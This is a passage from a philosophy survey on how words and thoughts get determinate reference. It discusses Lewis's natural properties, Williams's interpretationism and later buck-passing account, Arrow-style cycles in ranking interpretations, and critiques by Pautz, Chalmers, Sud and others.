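Another repair takes comparative naturalness as basic instead of defining it. On this view, nothing further explains why green is more natural than grue, or why biological kinds are, perhaps, more natural than kinds of artefact. It also wouldn't matter if physics had no bottom layer and properties became more and more natural without end. Lewis's definition of duplicates, however, needs a class of perfectly natural properties. He and Rae Langton later tried to define intrinsic properties without such a class, but Williams notes that their definition met problems that the original had avoided.

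For interpretationism, there is a more immediate difficulty. An interpretation assigns referents to many words at once, so we have to rank whole interpretations, and a ranking of single properties may not tell us how. Williams imagines a language with three predicates and three candidate interpretations, *A*, *B* and *C*, which rank as follows:

| Predicate | Most natural referent | Next | Least natural referent |
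|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | *A*'s | *B*'s | *C*'s |
| "tree" | *B*'s | *C*'s | *A*'s |
| "human" | *C*'s | *A*'s | *B*'s |

Interpretation *A* assigns more natural referents than *B* to "rock" and "human". *B* assigns more natural referents than *C* to "rock" and "tree", and *C* assigns more natural referents than *A* to "tree" and "human". If the interpretation that does better on more words is more eligible, *A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C* and *C* beats *A*. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

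Measuring naturalness by length of definition would solve the problem, because we can add lengths. Suppose that the definitions for "rock", "tree" and "human" have 10, 30 and 11 connectives on interpretation *A*, 11, 10 and 20 on *B*, and 12, 11 and 10 on *C*. These figures agree with the table, and the totals are 51, 41 and 33, so *C* is the most eligible because it has the lowest total. But someone who takes only comparisons as basic has no figures to add. We could say that naturalness comes in basic degrees that add up like lengths, but the more structure a basic notion has, the more we accept without explanation.

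Williams wondered whether a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that the problem is insoluble. Arrow considered ways of combining several voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a single consistent ranking. He proved that none of them meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of the voters' rankings.
- If every voter ranks one candidate above another, so does the combined ranking.
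- How two candidates compare depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No voter's preferences always prevail regardless of everyone else's.

Here the words are the voters and the interpretations are the candidates. A rule that broke the last condition might always prefer the interpretation with the more natural referent for "rock", however bizarre its referents for "tree" and "human". Williams found the second and fourth conditions plausible but wasn't sure that the other two apply to interpretations. Hansen and Morreau, who took up the suggestion, have argued that a version of the theorem does create a problem here. Showing that real properties never rank in the patterns that produce cycles might avoid this problem, but it's hard to see how to show this without a measure of naturalness.

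In a 2010 draft, Williams preferred to take the eligibility of whole theories as basic, if anything has to be. This draws on Sider's view that people ought to think in concepts that match the world's structure. People can't do this perfectly, so we might evaluate a theory by how close it comes, much as we evaluate a forecast by its accuracy. This avoids the cycle, but only by assuming the ranking we wanted to explain. Williams doubted that many people would accept it.

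### Measuring simplicity in English

The third repair keeps Lewis's method of counting connectives but changes the language in which we write the definitions. If we choose English, "cat", "shoe" and "green" all have very short definitions, and grue still has a longer one. Williams calls this parochial eligibility. It requires no controversial metaphysics, and semanticists already write their theories in English plus some technical terms.

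But English is an odd standard for interpreting other people's words. Suppose French speakers use "vert" almost as we use "green", but apply it to slightly bluer things. "Vert" should then stand for a slightly bluer colour. Suppose also that the shortest English description of that colour has six connectives, and that French speakers accept four sentences that would be false if "vert" meant green. If we give each candidate one point per connective and one per false sentence, and pick the candidate with the lowest total, green wins with 4 points to the bluer colour's 6. French speakers would then be talking about green and making four mistakes, which gives English speakers' distinctions an authority they don't deserve.

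Williams also imagines the Ectoplasmians, who live in a world made of different stuff from ours. English has no words for the basic properties of their world and may have no way of describing most of the things they talk about. The Ectoplasmians can presumably still refer to those things. Lewis's own measure would handle this case easily, because it starts from whatever properties are fundamental in their world.

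The demonstrative "that" causes a different problem, because if we can point out a permuted version of green and call it "that property", its definition is as short as green's. Every permuted interpretation might become perfectly eligible in the same way. The account may also be circular, since English contains the words "refers" and "true". Finally, if "mass" is a basic term of English, the account predicts only that Newton's word referred to mass, not whether this was rest mass or relativistic mass.

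Some of these problems go away if we improve the language first. Williams suggests removing its semantic words, adding a word for every colour similar to green, and replacing terms that rest on a confusion. A physicist improving English would distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass and might keep "mass" for the more important one, which would give the verdict about Newton that Williams wants. Or we could use the completed vocabularies of physics, chemistry and biology. Neither change helps much with the Ectoplasmians. Williams is prepared to say that, strictly speaking, they don't refer, and that their words stand in a similar relation based on another language. This is hard to accept, because they might have just as much reason to deny that *we* refer.

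The improved account is still arbitrary, because "spork" would be a basic term if we started with the English of 2000 but not with the English of 1900. Field once argued that a list of what each word refers to is no more a theory of reference than a list of each element's valence is a theory of chemical bonding. He later became less sure that reference explains anything in the way valence does. Williams distinguishes two possibilities. If facts about reference explain a good deal by themselves, a list of favoured properties is not an adequate basis for them. But if only the truth conditions of sentences explain anything, and reference matters just because it helps to generate them, we could combine a serious theory of convention with an arbitrary standard for choosing grammars.

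Maya Eddon and Christopher Meacham have sought a more general way to do without perfectly natural properties. Several philosophers had already revised Lewis's account of laws so that it no longer needs such properties, for example by making the best system relative to a choice of vocabulary. Eddon and Meacham compare these revisions and extend the strategy to duplication, intrinsic properties, causation, counterfactuals and reference. If this works, a theory of reference without natural properties would be less ad hoc, because it would be part of a systematic revision. But if the revised theory still relies on a choice of vocabulary, its defenders will also have to deal with "vert".

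### Is it a convention which properties attract reference?

Williams's 2010 draft has a more radical response to the charge of arbitrariness, based on Field's 1975 argument about causal theories of reference. Sensible Sandy measures eligibility as Lewis did. Crazy Cate applies a permutation to the perfectly natural properties and measures the length of every definition in terms of the resulting properties. Suppose she uses the permutation that moved Ann, Bob and Cy one place along. The definition of the shifted version of "tall" in Cate's language is then exactly as long as the definition of ordinary tallness in Sandy's. Cate's theory therefore selects the shifted interpretation, on which "Ann" refers to Bob.

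Sandy and Cate agree about the truth conditions of every sentence, and neither uses semantic terms to explain how words get their referents. If we need only truth conditions from semantics for the rest of our theorising, Cate's theory works as well as Sandy's. Sandy's theory matches what we actually call "reference", but Field took this to show only which of the two relations we happen to use. He concluded that the choice between them is a convention, like driving on the right.

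Given the relation we do use, "Ann" refers to Ann, so this doesn't imply that reference is indeterminate. It also allows some choices to be better than others. A country could have its drivers change sides of the road at midday, but anyone with a slow watch would be in danger. Cate's theory seems perverse in a similar way. It interprets the statement that a ball fell because a child pushed it as a needlessly complicated explanation involving other objects and shifted properties. Her approach would also separate semantics from the other sciences, since in her case the simplest theory of the data would not be the right one.

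These criticisms assume that Sandy's properties are the simpler ones. Sider's view would support this assumption, because it makes matching the world's structure a goal for all thinking. Unless something like it is true, Cate can say that Sandy's explanations are the complicated ones by her own standard. The parochial theorist is in a weaker position than Lewis, because a standard based on English obviously favours the properties that English speakers already talk about. Williams is willing to accept that the choice may then be entirely conventional.

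Field's argument also depends on the claim that only truth conditions matter. Williams has argued elsewhere that reference has to be stable for people to gain knowledge by deduction. But this doesn't help against Cate, whose referents are strange but stable.

### Do logical words need natural meanings?

Lewis's examples of natural and unnatural meanings mostly involve predicates, and many philosophers who accept natural properties doubt that there is anything similar for "something", "or" and "not". Sider thinks there is. Our use of "everything" is compatible with a meaning on which it behaves normally in the sentences people have uttered and bizarrely in the others. According to Sider, the word has its normal meaning because that meaning matches the structure of reality. An opponent could reply that use would settle the meaning if it included what people would say if they were perfectly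 rational and could utter any sentence.

Sud gives an argument that this reply doesn't answer, because the argument assumes that every sentence already has its correct truth condition. We can think of the meaning of "something" as a function that takes a property to the proposition that something has it. Let *p* be a proposition that our language can't express. There is then a property that everything has if *p* is true and nothing has if *p* is false. A bent meaning for "something" works normally except that it takes this one property to the proposition that monkeys fly. No predicate of our language expresses the property, since applying such a predicate to anything would express *p*, so the exception never changes a sentence's truth condition. Every predicate also keeps its ordinary meaning, so the naturalness of predicates gives no reason to prefer the normal meaning of "something".

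This matters even though the bent meaning licenses all the same inferences as the normal one, because Sud shows that the meanings of predicates can change too. In one example, people live in a world without quarks and have no words for them, but they have the predicate "non-self-identical", which necessarily applies to nothing. A rival interpretation assigns it the property of being an up quark. We can pretend that this property is perfectly natural, and suppose that nothing in their world could have been a quark. They have names only for things in their world, so applying the predicate to a named thing still gives a necessarily false sentence.

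"Something is non-self-identical" would now be true in worlds with up quarks, but the interpreter can prevent this by reinterpreting "something" so that being an up quark counts as a property that nothing could have. With similar adjustments to "or" and "not", Sud proves that every sentence keeps its truth condition. We may be in the same position with respect to fundamental properties that nothing in our world has. The argument makes some disputable assumptions about which properties things have essentially, though Sud reasonably thinks that a theory of reference shouldn't depend on whether quarks could have been something else.

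If this is right, anyone who believes in natural properties because they prevent radical indeterminacy should also believe in natural meanings for logical words. Lewis's measure, as Williams reconstructs it, already favours the normal meanings, because the language of definitions contains ordinary logical words and bent meanings take extra clauses to define. But the measure includes no reason for choosing that language. Williams thinks that some of the choices, such as which connectives to include, are purely conventional. But it matters whether "everything" is unrestricted. Someone who wants there to be no suffering at all wants more than someone who wants there to be none in a certain region, and a good theory should allow that people can have the stronger desire.

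### Knowing where the natural divisions lie

Button and Jared Warren have asked how, if there is a correct measure of naturalness, humans could have found out which properties score well on it. On Lewis's theory, people can refer to natural properties without knowing which ones they are, as the Romans did. But a philosopher who claims that "simultaneous" has always stood for one interesting relation needs some reason to think that the relation is more natural than its rivals.

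A defender of reference magnetism can reply that scientific reasoning already requires knowledge of this kind. As Goodman described it, people generalise about green and not about grue, and they revise their choice of properties in light of experience. They have no independent proof that they started with the right ones. Anyone who isn't a sceptic about induction has to assume that our sense of which properties are suitable for it is roughly right. If the same properties attract reference, we need no further ability to recognise them.

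This may be the best reply available, but it shows less than it seems to. Someone can think it reasonable to give some theories a higher initial probability than others without believing that any properties attract reference. The reply also best supports a measure of what Weatherson calls epistemic naturalness. It gives less support to a measure based on microphysics, on which being an electron would count as very natural even though Weatherson has doubts about generalising from one electron to another.

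## Can fine-grained thoughts and conventions fix what words refer to?

Many grammars can match Lewis's conventions, because those conventions pair sentences only with sets of possible worlds. Williams considers requiring grammars to match finer-grained conventions, which pair sentences with beliefs that have particular objects and properties as parts. We might then need naturalness much less to choose among grammars.

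Williams calls this strategy buck-passing, because it explains the reference of words by the content of thoughts, which then needs its own explanation. Lewis had already done this in part by taking the truth conditions of sentences from people's beliefs. Williams suggests taking the reference of words from thought as well.

### A convention about a red square

Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, restates Lewis's account roughly as follows: a sentence means *p* in a population if, by convention, speakers believe *p* when they utter it and hearers come to believe *p*. On this account, *p* could be a set of worlds, but it could also be a structured proposition such as ⟨the square, redness⟩, whose parts are a certain square and redness.

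Suppose a red square and a blue circle are on a table, and Ann points at the square and says "that square is red". An interpreter reinterprets her words by exchanging the square and the circle and mapping every other object to itself. On this interpretation, "that square" refers to the circle, and "red" stands for a property called swap-redness. In any world, the circle is swap-red if and only if the square is red, the square is swap-red if and only if the circle is red, and anything else is swap-red if and only if it is red.

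| | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "That square" refers to | the square | the circle |
| "Red" stands for | redness | swap-redness |
| The sentence is true in | worlds where the square is red | worlds where the square is red |
| The sentence expresses | ⟨the square, redness⟩ | ⟨the circle, swap-redness⟩ |

If the convention links the sentence to a set of worlds, both interpretations match it. But if the convention is to utter the sentence only when one believes ⟨the square, redness⟩, the permuted interpretation doesn't match it. Ann may not have noticed the circle, and she has never thought about swap-redness. On the permuted interpretation, she and everyone else who uses the sentence would regularly say things they don't believe.

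This assumes that an interpretation fits only if it assigns to each sentence exactly what speakers believe when they utter it. No account of language can be that strict, since someone who complains that the queue was ten miles long doesn't believe that it was. Williams thinks fit has to allow for exaggeration, metaphor, loose speech and hints, so an interpretation should count as fitting if it lets us explain people's habits of speech.

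But once fit is this relaxed, the permuted interpretation might fit after all. Suppose Ann's sentence means that the circle is swap-red. If she could reverse the permutation, she would know that the circle is swap-red exactly when the square is red. She could then use the sentence to convey that the square is red, and her hearers could work this out in the same way. Williams notes the problem but says only that there is a fine line to walk.

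An interpretationist could require that speakers be disposed to do the reasoning that an interpretation attributes to them. This seems to allow for exaggeration, since people who exaggerate can usually say that they were exaggerating, and they correct hearers who take them literally. Speakers don't correct hearers for failing to undo a permutation. The requirement can't be very strict, since most people couldn't explain how they understand a metaphor, but even a loose version would exclude an interpretation on which Ann reasons about swap-redness, because she has no disposition to think about it at all.

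### Bent rules and the language of thought

An interpreter can also keep the permuted referents by changing the rule for combining words. "That square" still refers to the circle and "red" still stands for swap-redness, but the new rule swaps the square and the circle back before combining the parts. The sentence then expresses ⟨the square, redness⟩, which is exactly what Ann believes, so she doesn't have to undo the swap herself.

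Fine-grained conventions don't exclude this grammar, because they still apply to whole sentences. Williams accepts that bent rules of composition, which Lewis used naturalness to exclude, remain a threat. The strategy therefore needs a standard of simplicity for grammars, though that standard may need to exclude less. The bent grammar has an extra clause in its main rule, which makes it less simple on any measure that doesn't start from permuted properties. Williams suggests that even a parochial standard, such as simplicity in English, might be more attractive once fit leaves little room for arbitrary choices.

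He later proposed a different standard. According to Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, the correct interpretation of a public language depends on patterns in the attitudes that its sentences conventionally express. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, a review of the book, explains how this works for an imaginary woman called Sally. Conventions pair the finitely many sentences that Sally actually utters with the contents of her beliefs. The correct theory of her whole language is the simplest one that fits these pairs, and the simplest theory is the one with the shortest statement in her own language of thought. (A language of thought is a hypothetical system of representations in the brain, with word-like parts that combine into sentence-like wholes.)

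This would solve several of the problems about measuring naturalness. If Sally has a basic mental term for dogs, the axiom for her word "dog" is short however many layers of particles make up a dog. French speakers presumably have a mental term for the slightly bluer colour they call "vert", so English has no special authority over them. The Ectoplasmians can refer to the things in their world if they can think about them. But all these results now depend on what the mental terms stand for. Pautz adds that if people have a language of thought, this is only a contingent fact. Someone whose mind worked differently might still speak a meaningful language, and Williams would need another account of simplicity for her.

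If there were conventions for single words, we wouldn't need to extract their referents from whole sentences. Keiser (2020), in *Language without information exchange*, argues that language rests on using utterances to direct people's attention, rather than to give them beliefs, and that this removes the problem about words. If people conventionally use "that square" to direct attention to the square, a grammar on which it refers to the circle is wrong about the convention. This is promising for names and demonstratives, but it's less obvious what "very" or "had" directs anyone's attention to.

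### What would thoughts have to contain?

Williams says a buck-passer has to explain what gives thoughts their fine-grained content, how rich this content is, and how much of it people could have without a language.

Convention presumably can't explain the content of thoughts, since the strategy uses thoughts to explain conventions. Williams mentions the option of applying global descriptivism to sentences in a language of thought. Stalnaker gives a reason to doubt that this would help. On that theory, someone who thinks that Aristotle was fond of dogs thinks, roughly, that whatever best fits everything he accepts about "Aristotle" was fond of whatever best fits everything he accepts about "dogs". Any change in his opinions therefore changes the content of nearly all of them, and two people who disagree about anything share hardly any beliefs. But a fine-grained convention requires people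 to share the belief they use the sentence to express.

A global descriptivist could reply that the descriptions only pick out the referent, so people who describe Aristotle differently can still share beliefs about him. Stalnaker wonders why anyone who explains communication this way would still want an account of content based on what is inside the thinker. The question is awkward for Lewis, who did want such an account, but not for a buck-passer, who can give it up.

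People who agree that the square is red may have different beliefs in the sense that interested Lewis. If Ann has the square on her right and Ben has it on his left, they must reach in different directions to pick it up. Lewis would explain this by saying that Ann ascribes to herself the property of having a red square on her right, and Ben doesn't. Sandgren's *Private Investigators and Public Speakers* defends a claim from Lewis's 1997 paper "Naming the Colours", that we typically can't infer the content of a belief from the content of the sentence that expresses it, or vice versa. Sandgren argues that the two kinds of content have different theoretical roles and should therefore be sensitive to different things.

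Ann's and Ben's beliefs both attribute redness to the same square, and fine-grained conventions would have to use this shared content. It is closer to the content of ordinary belief reports, which Lewis's theory set aside, so a buck-passer needs a theory of it.

The contents may also have to be very rich. The strategy would be simplest if each English sentence expressed a belief with a part for every word. Beliefs would then have parts for "and", "every" and "very", and for whatever distinguishes "Ann slept" from "Ann had been sleeping". But languages mark different distinctions. Mandarin verbs, for example, have no tense endings. So either everyone's thoughts contain all the distinctions that any language makes, or the structure of people's thoughts depends on the language they speak. Williams calls it extreme to hold that thought can reproduce every complexity and quirk of natural language.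 The second option threatens to make the explanation circular.

A more modest proposal lets conventions cover simple sentences and leaves the rest to the grammar. If "that square is red" and "that square is very red" each go with a recognisable belief, a grammar can assign to "very" whatever value accounts for the difference. No part of either belief has to correspond to "very". The structured beliefs can then be fairly simple, but some words apply only to things that nobody can perceive.

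### Words for things nobody can see

In a cloud chamber, charged particles leave visible trails of droplets. Physicists watching one say "there's an electron" when they see a certain kind of thin, curved track. The convention might be to utter this sentence only when one believes that there's an electron. But if the physicists can have that belief only because they have a word for electrons, the belief can't explain how the word got its meaning. The convention might instead be to utter the sentence only when one believes that there is a track of that kind. This isn't circular, but it seems to turn "electron" into a word for tracks. Williams remarks that a theory that paired sentences with such conditions would look little like the ones in contemporary semantics.

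Williams's answer relies on the relaxed notion of fit. The physicists habitually say "there's an electron" when they see a track. If "electron" refers to electrons, we can explain this habit by assuming that people assert a sentence only when they have suitable evidence that it's true. The interpretation therefore fits the convention, even though the convention links the sentence only to tracks.

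The answer looks better when we consider more than one sentence. The physicists also say that electrons are moving through a copper wire when they are looking at the needle of a meter. They say that an electron left a track, which would make no sense if "electron" referred to the track. An interpreter who stuck to observable conditions would need a different meaning for "electron" in nearly every sentence, whereas taking the word to refer to electrons works for all of them.

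It is much less clear that fit can exclude a permutation of things that nobody observes. An interpreter could swap an electron and a proton in a distant star, and reinterpret "electron", "proton" and "negatively charged" to match. Every sentence would keep its truth condition. Nobody has a perceptual belief about either particle, so conventions about tracks and needles don't count against the swap. Ordinary simplicity would count against it, but Williams's later standard is simplicity in the speaker's language of thought. That standard excludes the swap only if the physicists already have a mental term for electrons, and the original question was whether they could have one without the word.

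Williams hints at a way for them to have one when he says that thoughts beyond arithmetic would need further resources, such as Lewis's method for defining theoretical terms, which Lewis used for "pain" and "belief". A physicist might think of electrons as the things that leave tracks like these, repel one another, and so on, using concepts she already has. The explanation would then not be circular, provided those concepts include ones like causing and repelling and have determinate content themselves. But her thought would contain a description of electrons rather than the property of being an electron, so it would be less fine-grained than the thought about the square.

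### Can people think about everything before they can talk about it?

In his summary of *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2021) maintains that language always inherits its content from thought. Pautz (2021) thinks this is true only of simple thoughts. One of his counterexamples is the belief that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth. He asks us to imagine that Sally is one of our ancestors and has normal human experiences but no language. He thinks nobody can describe something she could do or experience that would give her this belief rather than a vaguer one.

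Suppose Sally has a brain mechanism that detects when exactly 1,920,762,973 grains of sand are in front of her and makes her scratch her head. It would still just look like a lot of sand to her. Pautz thinks it would be wrong to explain the scratching by saying she believes there are exactly that many grains. He argues that if thought never depended on the meaning of public words, then whatever gives us such beliefs could also be present in someone with no language. Apparently it couldn't, so some beliefs do depend on public language.

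Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, accepts that his theory allows Sally to have such beliefs, and counts this in its favour. He describes a creature without language that watches sheep enter a pen, remembers each one, and closes the gate after the eleventh. If the number it aims for changes as the flock changes, its behaviour is not just a reflex, and it seems natural to say that it wants eleven sheep in the pen. A creature with a vastly better memory could do the same with millions. Williams thinks language matters because it extends the abilities that give thoughts their content, for example by letting people write things down and reason together.

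Pautz can't object that the second creature isn't a normal human, because by "normal" he means having the normal range of experiences, and only the creature's memory is unusual. The example therefore seems to count against his claim that nothing Sally could do would be enough. The example works because a creature can visibly succeed or fail at keeping track of sheep. A belief about quantum mechanics, another of Pautz's examples, isn't tied to a task like that.

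Williams could also say that making and responding to certain sounds might be part of the behaviour that makes it right to attribute a belief about quantum mechanics to someone. That wouldn't be circular, because an interpreter can describe the sounds without saying what they mean. Pautz replies in his review that Sally seems to need words that express the belief, and that it's unclear why mere sounds should be necessary for some beliefs and not for others.

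Pautz prefers a mixed view, on which Sally can believe something either because that belief makes the best sense of her experiences and behaviour, or because she accepts a public sentence that means it. Language gets its content from her simple beliefs, and her sophisticated beliefs depend on sentences. This removes the circularity about electrons, but only if something other than belief explains what the sophisticated sentences mean. Pautz suggests applying Williams's principle directly to these sentences, so that their words refer to whatever makes the speaker most rational.

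Williams partly accepts Jackman's objection to Lewis that people's thoughts depend on the language they share. He thinks an interpreter should link the concepts that two people express with the same public word. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches could then have the same concept as the gardener she learned "elm" from. He holds that language can still get its content from thought. This seems right, as long as we can say what makes it the same word for both speakers without mentioning what it means.

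In response to Pautz, Williams also sketches a view on which public words are concepts. If storing and using an English sentence plays the same role in Sally's mental life as storing and using a mental one, she believes things by means of both. Whatever gives concepts their content would also give words theirs. There would be no puzzle about whether thoughts about electrons or the word "electron" came first. But words would no longer get their content from thoughts by convention, so this would hardly be buck-passing.

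### Does perception have its content less arbitrarily?

Even where words inherit their content from thoughts, explaining words by appeal to thoughts is progress only if the content of thoughts is easier to explain. Williams sees one reason to hope that it is. Nothing about the name "Aristotle" makes it suitable for Aristotle rather than a teacup, and only facts outside the name relate it to him. But it seems no coincidence that squarish experiences represent squares. Williams mentions a tradition, associated with John Locke, on which experiences represent things by resembling them.

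The contrast is suggestive, but it may be partly verbal. An experience isn't literally square, and perhaps we call it squarish only because it represents something square. If so, we still need to explain why it represents something square.

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, explains how concepts could get determinate content from perception, if perception has it. Perception attributes properties to objects, such as a certain shade of red to a thing in a certain place. When Ann takes her experience at face value, she judges that the thing has that shade. If this step preserves content, her concept of the shade inherits its content from her experience, even if perception and thought use different systems of representation. Chalmers thinks an interpretationist who starts with perception can rule out permuted interpretations in this way, without also relying on what it would be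 reasonable for people to believe.

Williams replies that permutations also affect perception. On his account, a perceptual state's function determines what it represents, much as a metal strip in a thermostat represents a certain room temperature because its function is to bend at that temperature. This gives content to whole states, but Chalmers's proposal needs content for their parts. We might say that a part of Ann's experience represents redness if its function is to respond to things being red. But the square is red in exactly the worlds where the circle is swap-red. Unless we can distinguish causes that necessarily occur together, anything with the function of responding to redness also has the function of responding to swap-redness.

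The obvious answer is that light from the square caused Ann's experience and the circle had nothing to do with it. Most people would find this convincing, and it is a good reason to distinguish causes more finely. Williams doesn't want to build such fine distinctions into the foundations of his theory, so he relies on rationality instead. He argues that interpreting Ann's concepts as standing for properties like swap-redness makes her less reasonable, because such properties are not fit to explain what she observes.

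## Can thoughts have determinate content without a constraint from natural properties?

Philosophers who want to do without Lewis's presumption in favour of natural contents still need something to exclude the perverse interpretations. Some rely on ordinary assumptions about what people believe and want, and others on standards of good reasoning, conscious experience or causes. Several of these theories still appeal to natural properties, but to explain something other than content.

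### Presumptions about soup and mud

Schwarz's proposal to replace Lewis's general principle with specific presumptions about soup, mud and so on is the simplest. In Lewis's model, each presumption limits the probabilities and values an interpreter can assign. For example, a presumption that people think their soup is less than 50% likely to become a kangaroo excludes the swapped interpretation of Mary and allows the original, without any reference to naturalness. Another presumption might be that people who have seen many emeralds, all of them green, expect the next one to be green.

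In support, Schwarz notes that many theories of content are meant to work with even less, using only constraints on how perception causes beliefs. This is weak support, since those theories may also leave content indeterminate.

The number of presumptions isn't a decisive objection if, as Lewis thought, people know folk psychology the way they know grammar. But linguists look for a rule that explains how speakers can judge endless new sentences, and it seems reasonable to look for one here too.

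A worse problem is that the presumptions have to allow for unusual evidence. If Mary had grown up with a practical joker who replaced her soup with a kangaroo whenever she left the kitchen, she might reasonably expect it to happen again. So the presumption must be that people don't expect this unless their evidence supports it, and we need to know when evidence supports a belief. Schwarz could add a separate presumption for every possible course of evidence, but the list would amount to a complete inductive method. It would also be hard to extend to creatures whose lives are so unlike ours that folk psychology has no presumptions about them.

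### Making people as reasonable as possible

In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams instead offers a general standard, on which the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her most rational, both structurally and substantively, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. Structural rationality concerns how her attitudes fit together. It requires her to update her probabilities correctly and to choose what she expects to be best, but it allows her not to care what happens to her on future Tuesdays. If her initial probabilities were strange enough, it also allows her to conclude from an ordinary morning that the world will explode tomorrow. Substantive rationality concerns what she believes and wants, and requires her to respond to good reasons.

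In an example from Pautz, an enemy throws a rock at Sally, who has no language, and she moves out of the way. She presumably believes that the rock is coming towards her and wants to avoid the pain. But an interpreter could say that she believes the rock is flying away, wants it to hit her, and expects that moving aside will magically turn it round. Both interpretations explain what she does. The second gives her a belief that contradicts what she sees, a desire for pain and a groundless belief in magic, so on Williams's theory it is incorrect. The theory also counts against the interpretation on which Mary expects a kangaroo, because she has no reason to expect one.

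Goodman's puzzle shows why structural rationality isn't enough. Suppose Sally has seen 500 emeralds, all green and all before time *t*. Let *G* be the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and *R* the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. Both imply that the emeralds she has seen would be green, so Bayes's theorem gives

P(*G* | evidence) / P(*R* | evidence) = P(*G*) / P(*R*).

The 500 emeralds don't change how probable *G* is relative to *R* for Sally. An interpreter can therefore describe her as expecting grue emeralds by giving her initial probabilities that make *R* a thousand times more probable than *G*. To exclude this interpretation, Williams needs to claim that the 500 emeralds give her a reason to believe that all emeralds are green and no reason to believe that they are all grue. As Williams acknowledges, a subjective Bayesian would reject this claim, because subjective Bayesians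 consider any coherent initial probabilities as reasonable as any others. The theory therefore settles what Sally thinks only if subjective Bayesianism is false.

The theory also applies to concepts for which naturalness seems to be the wrong standard. In an imaginary society called Utilitas, people blame anyone who fails to produce as much pleasure as possible. In another, Kantopia, they blame anyone who acts in a way that they couldn't will as a general law. The two societies seem to disagree about which actions are wrong, and they can disagree only if their concepts stand for the same property. Williams assumes for the sake of the example that the Kantopians are right about what wrongness is. It is reasonable to blame someone directly because you judge that he acted wrongly and had no excuse, but not directly because you judge that he could have produced more pleasure. So the interpretation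 that makes the citizens of Utilitas most reasonable is that their concept stands for wrongness and they are mistaken about what is wrong.

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson tried to explain this kind of disagreement by arguing that moral properties are highly natural. Williams replies by imagining a society of egoists who think an action is wrong if it fails to serve the agent's own interests. Self-interest may be a basic notion in economics or psychology, and so just as natural as wrongness. If the egoists' concept stood for failing to serve one's own interests, more of their beliefs would be true, with no loss of naturalness. Fit and naturalness together would therefore imply that the egoists aren't mistaken about morality. Dogramaci (2021) also defends moral realism, but criticises Williams's attempt to establish moral disagreement by maximising rationality.

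### Does naturalness come back through induction?

Williams's theory needs to explain why green emeralds support a generalisation about green and not one about grue. One possible explanation is that green is metaphysically more natural. Williams's principle of Inductive Metaphysical Privilege is that, other things being equal, people have more reason to generalise about a property the more natural it is. Adding this principle, which Williams calls contentious, yields a limited version of Lewis's presumption. The theory then favours natural properties as the referents of concepts that people use in induction, but not of other concepts. If Sally has a concept of grue and refuses to generalise with it, taking the concept to stand for green would make her *less* reasonable, because she would be ignoring good evidence about green things.

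There is a similar problem with Williams's claim that permuted properties like swap-redness are unfit to explain what people observe. Imogen Dickie objected that ordinary properties might not explain it either. In her example, Sally sees red balls turn upwards and infers that all red balls do, but a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet on a whim. Redness explains nothing in Sally's world, so interpreting her concept as standing for redness seems to make her no more reasonable than interpreting it as standing for a permuted property.

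Williams replies that Sally is justified anyway, because her hypothesis, though false, is a good explanation of her data. To defend this reply, Williams has to say that a property's fitness for explanation doesn't depend on whether it explains anything in the world where the thinker lives. Naturalness is the example given of a characteristic that is stable in this way.

Williams could instead treat it as a basic fact about reasons that some properties support induction and others don't. That would avoid any commitment to properties that physicists will discover, but it would still divide properties into better and worse ones, much as Weatherson's epistemic naturalness does. For Williams, as for Lewis, the division couldn't depend on which generalisations people happen to make.

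It is also unclear whether a reduction of content can appeal to reasons. Facts about reasons aren't facts about what anyone believes or means, so the explanation need not be circular. But they aren't obviously physical facts either. Pautz notes that Williams appeals to normative facts without reducing them to natural ones. Chalmers objects that a naturalistic theory of content along these lines requires a naturalistic account of rationality, which would be a huge task if it is possible at all. Someone who thinks that facts about reasons are simply part of the world can accept what Williams offers. But if semantic facts must come from physics, biology and the like, as Field demands, then facts about reasons still have to be explained in those terms, though this may be easier than explaining content directly.

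Chalmers also doubts that induction and morality help to determine what people think, because we can easily imagine an amoral person and, with only a little more difficulty, a person who never learns from experience. It is much harder to imagine someone who believes that the match is off if it's raining, believes that it's raining, and sees no reason to conclude that the match is off.

The contrast is real, but Williams's theory allows for irrational people. A man who bets after every green emerald that the next one won't be green is hard to interpret as a normal reasoner, unless he wants to lose his money. The theory excludes only irrationality that a more reasonable interpretation could explain away, such as an expectation about unobserved soup that makes no difference to anything the person would ever do. It's less obvious that we can imagine this kind of irrationality, rather than just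 describe it.

### Starting from conscious experience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* defines the phenomenal intentionality theory as the view that some mental states are about things because of what it is like to be in them, and that all other aboutness derives at least partly from theirs. In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, Pautz (2021) agrees that experience comes first but objects that defenders of this theory don't explain enough, since appealing to conscious experience doesn't show how someone comes to believe, for example, that democracy is in trouble. Pautz therefore combines experience with Lewis's method of interpretation.

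Pautz describes how a theory of this kind might work for Sally. Her experience presents something as moving towards her, and what is going on inside her determines this, whatever is outside. An experience with this content gives her a reason to believe that something is moving towards her. Similarly, pain and pleasure may give her reasons to want some things and avoid others. The best interpretation then attributes to her beliefs and desires that are reasonable given her experiences.

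One argument for giving experience this role concerns Karl, who has no language and is starving when he first tastes vanilla ice cream. As he eats, a fault in his brain swaps some inner symbols for ten seconds, so that the symbols that used to go with disgusting, bitter food occupy the places where his brain stores beliefs and desires. The ice cream still tastes the same to him, and he keeps eating. If beliefs were inner sentences that kept their old meanings, Karl would briefly believe that the ice cream was disgusting, and want it anyway. Pautz thinks Karl obviously still believes that it tastes good.

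But experience alone doesn't rule out Mary's kangaroo. A bowl of soup looks and tastes the same to her whatever happens to it when she turns away, so a theory like Pautz's also needs standards of reasonable belief about what she doesn't observe.

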